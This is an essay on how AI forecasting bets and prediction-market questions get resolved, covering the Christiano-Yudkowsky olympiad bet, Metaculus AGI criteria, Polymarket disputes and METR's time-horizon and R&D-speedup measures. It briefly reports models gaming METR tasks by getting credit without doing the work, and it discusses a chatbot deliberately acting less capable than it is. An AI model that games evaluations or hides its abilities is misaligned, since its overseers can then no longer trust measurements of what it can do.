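- They couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but the AI could divide its computing power between a hundred approaches and pick one automatically.
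- A company could grade its own answers if the result looked defensible.
- If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle on a probability instead of "yes" or "no".

One of the two bettors wrote these rules alone, more than three years after the forecasts. But he published them before anybody knew the result, and they were specific enough that others could notice if he broke them.

### The hardest problem

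For his separate 4% forecast, Christiano wanted a mechanical rule for identifying the hardest problem. He chose problem 6, with two exceptions. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

A reader pointed out that the olympiad's organisers choose problems that are hard for people. In 2005, problem 3 was an inequality that a suitable program could have proved in one line. If problem 6 had been geometry that year, the bet's rule would have selected problem 3, even though it was easy for a machine.

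Christiano conceded that this could make his forecast too low. He thought there might be a 10% chance that the rule would pick an inequality of this kind over four olympiads, and a 50% chance that a serious AI effort would then solve it. That scenario alone has a 5% chance of happening. He suggested several better rules, including asking someone who hadn't seen any AI results which problem looked hardest for a machine.

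Gold medals have a similar weakness. A reader who had served on the jury of another mathematics competition thought that a program with special methods for certain problem types could have scored 35 points in 2015 without being able to attempt the hardest problem. Christiano had preferred the hardest problem as the test, partly because winning gold depends so much on that year's exam.

### Gold in July 2025

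OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that their experimental models had each solved the first five problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had scored 28 with more specialised systems that took longer.

Different people judged the two results. Google DeepMind worked with the olympiad's organisers, whose graders marked its answers, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI entered unofficially and had three former medallists grade its proofs. It also published the proofs, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

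Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons. A human team would do much better if its leader could give it extra days, rewrite the questions, offer hints, submit only the best of six answers or quietly withdraw after failing. Tao declined to comment on AI results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules had dealt with most of these worries for the bet, but a company could still fail in private. The rules also didn't forbid general advice, and Google had given its model some tips on approaching olympiad problems.

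Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals provided little information about progress because the exam had an unusual mix of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the unsolved sixth at 50.

Google had announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40. Solving five easier problems therefore showed no new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each got one submission per problem and made no logical mistakes on the five it solved.

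I think Epoch AI is right about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet was about what they had expected in 2021, and most of the evidence had arrived in between. Before the results, Christiano said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. Someone who had followed that progress would already have mostly changed her mind, and could reasonably find the medals unsurprising while still concluding that 8% had been too low.

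The exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two, which makes gold a worse measure of takeoff. With a second hard problem, the same models might have solved only four problems, and whether that was enough for gold would have depended on that year's threshold.

Both sides can also interpret the route to gold in their favor. Mowshowitz quotes a set of forecasts whose median date for AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Yudkowsky could point out that the first forecast was 18 years too late, while Christiano could respond that AI went from silver to gold in a year, with visible progress on the way, which is roughly what smooth improvement looks like.

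### Did both men accept the result?

A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the Manifold market had resolved "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have made a formal statement.

The market would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In principle, Yudkowsky could have declared himself the winner, although the market's creator promised to let the two confer first if they disagreed. Christiano's confirmation is much better evidence than a claim by Yudkowsky, because Christiano was the one who lost credibility.

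Mowshowitz called the result "not super clear cut", since Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked problem 6, which neither company's model solved. But Christiano had given separate forecasts for gold and for the hardest problem, so he could lose the bet on gold and still be right about the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no bits for it.

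Settling the medal question doesn't show whether Christiano changed his mind about takeoff as he had said he would. One reader said at the end that they had lost track of which underlying views had led to the disagreement.

### How the markets ruled

People could also bet on AI winning gold in several markets, which had different conditions and judges.

| Market | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
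| Manifold, play money | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | "Yes", as the reader of Christiano's post reported |
| Manifold, cash version | The same | Annulled |
| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI wins gold by the end of 2025 | "Yes" for mathematics |
| Manifold, public AI | Some outsiders can use the AI to get gold | "No" |
| Polymarket | Either of two outside prizes shows that an AI has won it | "Yes" traded at 0.1 cents near the end |

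The play-money market's price was above 80% in early 2025 and later fell to 45%. Some people doubted that any company would bother to enter and report a result. After OpenAI's announcement, the price jumped to 93%.

Manifold had also run a version with cash prizes but annulled it in December 2024, well before the olympiad. A trader who asked why it had closed was told that the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" and that the conversion to cash had been hasty. Another trader had warned that relying on how two people settle their own bet would leave a lot to "vibes".

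Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which covered several subjects, resolved "yes" for mathematics. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July. The winning models were experimental and not publicly available. But Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who reported getting gold-level answers from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by building a system around it. A trader could have argued about whether that system was still the same AI.

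Polymarket asked whether any AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad by 31 December 2025. Its resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, another prize contest. The answer would be "yes" if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

Struct, a website that displays Polymarket trades, records about $1 million of trading by 929 people. In the last trades it lists, around the deadline, a share that would pay $1 if the market resolved "yes" cost about a tenth of a cent. Those prices show that traders were almost certain of a "no" five months after the IMO's president had confirmed a gold-medal score, though they aren't a ruling.

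The traders apparently expected neither contest to declare a winner. The Grand Challenge called for a public program, and OpenAI and Google had used private ones. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, on a forum for users of a language for computer-checked proofs, one participant said that nobody had ever officially established the challenge's formal rules. Polymarket may therefore have made its answer depend on a contest with no settled way of deciding who had won.

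Polymarket used the same two sources for 2026. In Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, "yes" was trading at 82 cents around mid-2026. Traders may have expected the contests to recognise a winner this time, or some may have read only the headline.

Manifold's question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had simpler rules. It specified the 2025 problems and the human time limits, accepted formal or ordinary proofs, and required reliable publications to report the result within a month. Nobody had to wait for Christiano, Yudkowsky or a prize committee to settle it.

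### A bet on economic growth

Yudkowsky had said that a doubling of the world economy within four years was more likely on Christiano's view. Christiano replied by proposing a bet on a milder version. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, the economy would grow by more than 10% a year after inflation for four years in a row. That would make it at least 46% larger, whereas doubling would take growth of about 19% a year.

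This bet came much closer to their real disagreement, and Yudkowsky would have made the bold prediction. If he had given it a 5% chance, for example, four years of such growth would have earned Christiano log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits.

Yudkowsky would have found it hard to collect his winnings. Before 2045, he could win only if the end of the world looked too close for four years of fast growth to happen first. One sign might be growth of 50% in a single year, after less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay out only right before the end, under rather arbitrary conditions.

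He also wanted both men to find the accounting scheme plausible and to feel that the growth came from automation and not, say, recovery from a pandemic. It makes sense not to rely on official GDP alone, since statisticians could struggle to value new products or services that AI had made almost free. But the wording gave each man a veto. If official statistics showed four years of 11% growth and Yudkowsky thought the price adjustments were wrong, there was no third person to decide between them.

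## Questions that failed on forecasting platforms

Christiano and Yudkowsky could at least ask each other what they had meant. On a public platform, hundreds of strangers may forecast the same AI question, and its author may lose interest or disappear years before the answer is due. Some of these questions were annulled, and others led to arguments over money. A few remain open because nobody has much reason to run the tests that would settle them.

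### Four tests that nobody runs

The best-known AI question on Metaculus is about when somebody will build, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, required a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted with a person and a program and tried to tell which was which
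- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
- a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data
- learning Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring an underground temple, from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

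The system also has to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This rules out a chatbot with a separate Atari program attached.

About 1,800 people have made forecasts on a question that includes a school mathematics test. It was still open in mid-2026, a year after models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad, which goes far beyond school mathematics.

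In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found that only the Atari game had yet to be passed, according to Blockchain News (2026). A strict judge could object to at least two of the tests he counted as passed.

The SAT requirement in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* may disqualify every leading model because of its training data, however good it is at mathematics. One trader suspected that all current language models had seen SAT questions in training, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. If so, a company would have to train a new model without the exams to meet the requirement.

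The Turing test is much harder to pass than it sounds. According to *On the Loebner silver prize*, four judges in the traditional final took turns questioning each program and a human rival for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of them to win silver. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The program also has to hide knowledge that few people have, such as the exact population of Norway. An ordinary chatbot might give itself away by refusing a dangerous request in the polite, lecturing style its developers taught it.

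The question requires a system that passes "reliably", but even a perfect imitation of a person could fail. If the four judges couldn't tell the difference and guessed at random, at least two would guess wrong only 11 times in 16, or 69% of the time.

The organisers last used this format in 2018, and they discontinued the contest after holding it without judges in 2019. The Metaculus question's Turing test was therefore already out of use when the question opened in January 2020. The nearest substitute is a much easier test that lasted only five minutes. In that experiment, which traders discussed on Manifold's *AGI When?*, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, and the crowd forecast was 60%. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved.

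A company would need to build a chatbot that acts less clever than it is, keep SAT exams out of its training data, and teach it a 1980s Atari game to settle the main question. None of this would earn any money. When GPT-4 was new, a participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible* similarly argued that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when OpenAI or a similar organization would find it worthwhile.

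In early 2020 the crowd's median date was 2050. It later came down to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported. In June 2026, after that date had passed, the median on Metaculus was June 2028, and by July it was September 2027. Oddly, the expected date had slipped by more than a year and a half while AI was improving very quickly.

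There are two explanations for the delay. The forecasters may have been too optimistic about AI, or they may have read the resolution criteria more carefully and realised that nobody was going to run the tests. The median date doesn't show which, so the delay doesn't clearly support the gradualist view. The Decoder's headline also translated "weakly general" as "human-like", which suggests that most readers see little of the small print.

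### A stronger question with a model Ferrari

Metaculus has a second question about the first "general" AI system, rather than the first "weakly general" one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours, the participants can send images and audio, and the judges must try hard to expose the machine. The AI must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects that the XPT also used, and do well on a set of programming problems. It must also be able to use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

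This wording fixes some of the weaker question's problems. Any Turing test that Metaculus's administrators consider well designed will count, not just a particular contest. One successful demonstration is enough. In March 2026 the median forecast was September 2032, and by July it was November 2030.

However, critics complain that the criteria still don't match what most people mean by general AI. The tests are all fairly short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to do an office job that involves managing a project for months. The criteria would also exclude an AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the model car. And it is unclear how many forecasters have the model car in mind when they enter a date, and how many are just forecasting "AGI" as they understand it.

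One Manifold user created a market about this complaint, titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It will resolve "yes" if the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether some basic limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing medicines. The market stood at 76%, though with only seven traders. An obvious weakness is that the ruling depends on how the creator feels, with a poll of a few AI safety researchers as a possible backup.

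### When the contest stops

A question tied to a contest may become impossible to settle if the contest ends. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September, two years after the last contest. The median forecast from five forecasters was July 2031. Metaculus annulled the question as "ambiguous" and lists the resolution date as 14 March 2025. The writer could have avoided this by checking whether the contest still existed.

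The failure of a question about the Winograd contest was harder to foresee, since the organisers had held the contest in 2016 and offered it again in 2018. In June 2018, Anthony (2018), in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema*, asked how well the best AI would do at the next one, and 77 people gave a median forecast of 88.7%. According to the organisers' page on Commonsense Reasoning, the software company Nuance stopped sponsoring the contest and withdrew its $25,000 prize. Metaculus annulled the question on 31 December 2020.

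The crowd had been about right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) reports that several AI systems had passed 90% on Winograd schema problems by 2019. Its coauthors include three of the four people who had developed the contest over the years, among them Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, so a sceptic would have found it hard to dismiss their verdict. But because the question depended on a score in a particular contest, forecasters who had expected about 90% earned nothing, and anyone who had predicted 60% was not penalised.

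Annulled questions could bias the record of who was right about AI. People lose interest in a test once machines can pass it, so sponsors may be most likely to abandon a contest just when AI is about to win. Annulments would then remove correct forecasts of fast progress more often than correct forecasts of slow progress. The Winograd contest fits this pattern, though one case is weak evidence. Annulments could also put either camp at a disadvantage in other ways. For example, a company might stop publishing figures because they are disappointing, and the annulment could remove correct forecasts of slow progress.

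### The judge who bet "no"

Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 started from the Metaculus criteria but also required "industry experts" to agree. The creator, Victor Li, didn't say which experts he would ask or how many had to agree.

Traders quickly found gaps in the question. One objected that industry experts were biased and compared relying on them to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Others asked what would happen if nobody ran the Turing test but some experts thought an AI would pass, or if the experts declared success while Montezuma's Revenge remained unsolved. Li answered that he would resolve "yes" if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted this was vague and promised to use common sense.

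Li was also betting on "no". He more or less expected a weakly general AI to exist by the deadline, but doubted that the experts would recognise it. He may have been honest, and he told everyone about his bet, but he stood to gain if the experts didn't agree, and he would decide whether they had. A fast-takeoff forecaster who lost because Li ruled "no" would have good reason to reject the ruling.

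A question can also lose its judge. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, which left that market and several related ones without a judge. Somebody asked the traders whether these markets should copy the criteria of *AGI When?*, but those criteria were still a draft, and that market's description pointed to a Metaculus question for proposed tests. Traders who had bet under one definition of AGI therefore faced a possible switch to another after the price of their market had already moved.

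By contrast, Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* had a clear judge. The prediction came from a list for 2025 by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews, and the market's creator promised to follow Toews's own review of the list, even if everyone else disagreed. The creator said he might bet too, since he had no power over the ruling. The market resolved "no" on 15 December. Nobody could complain that the judge had broken the rules, but the result shows only what one columnist thought of his own prediction.

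### One launch, opposite payouts

In 2026, traders on several markets had to decide what counted as a release of Anthropic's Mythos model. News of the model leaked in March. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, but only for a small group of vetted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same architecture but blocks its most advanced abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Octagon AI (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model.

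On 1 September, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, again with restricted access. The same problem of deciding whether Anthropic had released Mythos to the public came up on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events.

| Market | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 9 June | The public can use a model with "Mythos" in its name, or one that Anthropic describes as "Mythos-class" | "Yes" |
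| Contracts that Octagon AI followed, before 1 August | A general release of Mythos | Price fell by 82 points to 7% on 9 June |
| Kalshi, next model | Anthropic ships its next Mythos-class model | "Yes" in September |
| Kalshi, public release | Anthropic releases Mythos to the public | No payout in September |

On Polymarket, whether Fable 5 clearly counted as a Claude Mythos release depended on the phrase "Mythos-class". BetaPoly's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) shows the rules that traders saw in May for a deadline of 30 June. A model had to be named Claude Mythos, or be confirmed as the leaked model by Anthropic or credible reporters. Fable 5 would have been a borderline case under those rules. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) preserves the rules of the 9 June market, which also accepted any model that Anthropic officially called "Mythos-class"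 or similar. People had traded about $792,000 on that market.

Two Kalshi markets produced different answers on the same afternoon. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) attributes the whole difference to a clause about who may use the model, and notes that traders who bet based on the headline lost money.

Nobody disputed which models Anthropic had launched or who could use them. Each ruling was defensible under its market's wording, and traders with the same beliefs about Anthropic's plans could win on one market and lose on another. But neither camp in the larger argument has reason to care whether Fable counts as Mythos.

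### The best model, alphabetically

Some of the largest AI markets are bets on which company has the best model. Polymarket settles them with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. According to Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31*, 3,554 people traded about $2 million on the top position in August 2025. The market for the end of that year drew 12,396 traders and about $6 million, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*.

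The wording is precise enough that a judge only has to check one table on one website at noon, New York time, on the last day of the month. But some of the details have nothing to do with which model is best. If two companies tie, Polymarket pays out on whichever comes first alphabetically, so Google beats xAI. On Kalshi, a tie defaults to a negative outcome, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. Someone who bet on Google could therefore win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi with the same scores.

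Markets can also use different tables. The August market used scores with "style control" off, while the September market described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* used scores with it on. Style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate. A trader who thinks one company's models are better but write in a less appealing style might bet on that company in September and against it in August.

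These rules are fair enough as long as traders read them, but the markets don't address the disagreement between the camps. Both camps expect some company to top the table every month, and neither view implies that it will be Google.

Polymarket's questions on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI look more relevant. They resolve "yes" if OpenAI or an official representative makes that announcement by the end of the year.

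| Deadline | Money traded | Outcome or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $907,000 | "No", according to PolyCoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* |
| End of 2025 | $358,000 | "Yes" traded at 0.1 cents near the end, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* |
| End of 2026 | $78,000 by mid-June 2026 | Open, in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* |

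Metaculus had a similar question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, which resolved "no".

All of these questions are easy to settle without defining AGI, because a judge only needs to know whether OpenAI has used the word. But OpenAI's choice of words depends on its marketing, contracts and fear of regulators as well as on its models. It could announce AGI early to impress investors, or stay quiet long after most experts thought it had succeeded. Gradualists would therefore dismiss a "yes" as hype, while fast-takeoff forecasters would attribute a "no" to OpenAI's caution.

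### How common are disputes?

Good figures exist for disputes, but not for annulments. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected the records of 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 and found 558 disputes, about one in 250. The disputed markets had a combined trading volume of $972 million. Sport accounted for 31.5% of them, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%.

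Polymarket leaves its rulings to a system called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. If someone does, the dispute can go to a vote among owners of UMA's digital tokens, who get more votes the more tokens they own.

The most famous dispute was over whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. UMA token holders voted "no", and traders who lost complained that a few large holders had too much power, though UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. The market had over $200 million of trading, more than a fifth of the total for all disputed markets.

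Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. They used 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. The researchers concluded that disputes come mostly from changing facts, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that clear wording isn't decisive.

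The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. A rule can be ambiguous in a way that nobody notices beforehand. For example, "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit?" seems clear until he wears something that is almost a suit. Disputes may also depend on how much money is at stake, and the models didn't have that information. A more modest reading is that someone who proofreads a question without imagining awkward outcomes will miss most of what later goes wrong.

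The models did much better once a dispute had begun. With web search, three of the five matched UMA's final ruling in 88–90% of the 259 disputed markets that had one. This suggests that most rulings were fairly predictable from public evidence. It doesn't show that they were right, because the study used UMA's decisions as the answer key.

The rate of one in 250 understates the problem because it leaves out most of the failures above. OpenAI's silence about AGI can undermine a question without anyone disputing it. A question that stays open until 2200, the official closing date for Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, will not appear in statistics on disputes or annulments for a very long time.

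### Facts, wording and spirit

People can disagree about a resolution because they disagree about what happened. In one forecasting survey for 2025, the organisers' figures had annualised AI revenue growing from about $4.5 billion to $30.5 billion, or almost sevenfold. One participant later heard that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which would make the growth less than fivefold. If the question had been whether revenue would grow at least sixfold, the answer would have depended on which starting figure the judge believed. Factual disputes like this can divide the camps when the facts are private, as many important facts about AI companies are. They tend to become easier to settle as better figures come out.

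Disputes over wording, such as those over the suit and Mythos, begin after everyone has accepted the facts. They can be bitter, but they usually divide only traders, who have money on opposite answers and would swap interpretations if they swapped bets. They can also divide the opposing camps when the disputed word is one the camps already argue about, and "Industry experts agree that it is weak AGI" contains at least two such words.

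The two camps are most likely to disagree when a question's wording conflicts with its intent, because they understand the intent differently. Suppose that in 2028 an AI takes over all AI research but can't assemble a model Ferrari. This would be close to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI beats people at every cognitive task before robots multiply. Metaculus would have to leave its stronger question open. The fast-takeoff camp could say that the decisive event had already happened and that the question failed to capture it. A gradualist could reply that physical work is the sort of bottleneck she had described, and that the question should stay open.

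In the opposite case, which underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to test-based questions, an AI passes all four tests but most companies still can't use it to replace anyone. Neither side would be cheating, because each had read "general AI" to mean what it cares about, and the resolution criteria describe something else.

A late resolution can also distort other questions. Metaculus has a forecast of how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, which is close to a forecast of takeoff speed. The median is 28 months, with a range from about 8 to 117. Suppose an AI capable of passing all four weak tests exists in 2026, but nobody demonstrates one until 2028 because nobody has tried to teach a chatbot to play Montezuma's Revenge. If superintelligence then arrives in 2029, the true gap is three years, but the recorded gap is only one if it is measured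 from the official resolution. The fast-takeoff camp would get credit for a much faster takeoff than actually happened.

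## Measures of AI progress and impact that could settle questions

Metaculus's questions about general AI have stayed open partly because nobody has a good reason to run the tests. A question writer can avoid this by choosing a number that somebody publishes anyway, such as a company's revenue or a country's GDP. But the number has to mean the same thing at the deadline as it did when people made their forecasts, and the two camps have to expect different values for it. None of the popular measures meets both conditions well.

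### The length of task AI can complete

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project called the trend in METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI completes half the time) the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to try most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it estimates how long a person would need.
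2. The AI model tries every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the AI works for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in that time, because METR's testers are new to each project and a computer can check most of the answers.

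Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an earlier estimate of 129 days, or about 4.2 months. Time horizons grow tenfold in a year at the first rate and sevenfold at the second.

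METR introduced harder tasks because the best models could do nearly all the old ones. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

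METR also sometimes corrects its figures. It first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then fixed a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered the figure to 12. A question on whether any model would pass 14 hours by the end of February would have looked like a "yes" for less than two weeks before the correction. METR also has to check for cheating, in which a model gets credit without doing the task. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes.

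Replacing the tasks causes a different problem by making earlier forecasts hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. In November, METR's highest figure was 27 hours, close to her original median, but it came from the new tasks. Whether she was right depends on which set of tasks her forecast was about.

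The choice of tasks can change a measured time horizon more than a year of AI progress does. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, while on typical tasks inside AI companies they are a third to half as long as on METR's. Time horizons therefore vary 40- to 60-fold even within software, and at one doubling every 3.6 months they would take 19 to 21 months to grow by that much.

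The two camps don't clearly disagree about METR's main number. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to improve quickly, so a rising time horizon is consistent with their view. *AI 2027* did make a bold prediction. In a typical path from its original model, AI can complete tasks that take people about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour figure is for only 50% success, so public models were far behind that path in November.

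But the AI Futures Project has also changed what it infers from time horizons. Kokotajlo used to guess that fully automated coding would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. Someone could therefore win a bet with him about time horizons and still find that he now expected automated coding sooner.

Tasks that need judgement would divide the camps better. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. However, these results depend on the opinions of METR's staff, whereas the main attraction of the time horizon is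 that a computer does most of the marking.

### The speedup inside AI companies

The fast-takeoff camp's argument depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders can't observe. The best attempt to measure it so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

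METR's main evidence was an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

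METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. The next table repeats this calculation with METR's other estimates, and with AI causing only half of the acceleration.

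| Total acceleration | AI's factor if it caused 50% | AI's factor if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

Suppose a forecast question asks whether AI has sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. All eight of these cases use the same test results, but the answer is "yes" in three and "no" in five, so a judge's ruling would depend mostly on METR's guess about causes.

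A sceptic can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it also admitted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic wrote in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The definition is more careful than most forecast questions, but the company and an informed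 reader still disagree about whether the event has happened.

A claim that progress is "twice as fast" also needs a unit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the index's annual rise increased from about 15 points to about 29. But a point at the top of the scale may represent a much larger or smaller gain in ability than a point lower down. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, so they can't support claims about acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

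Researchers can also ask programmers how much AI helps them, or time them with and without it. METR used to time programmers in randomised trials, but its *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable because some developers wouldn't take part, or held back certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task meant little.

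In August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed very different estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. METR's trial gave a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and coding to be fully automated when the speedup reaches about 20. That would take 13 months starting from 4, 21 months from 2, and 44 months from 1.04. Camps that agree on the trend could therefore still differ by more than two years on when coding will be fully automated, because they disagree about the current speedup.

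### How the *AI 2027* authors scored themselves

Most of the confusion over the best-known scoring of a fast-takeoff forecast came from uncertainty about a starting value. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the numbers in their scenario with what had actually happened. They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

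| Quantity | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A rising curve | 104% or 66% of the pace |
| Speedup of AI research | 1.5 times by early 2026 | 17% of the pace |

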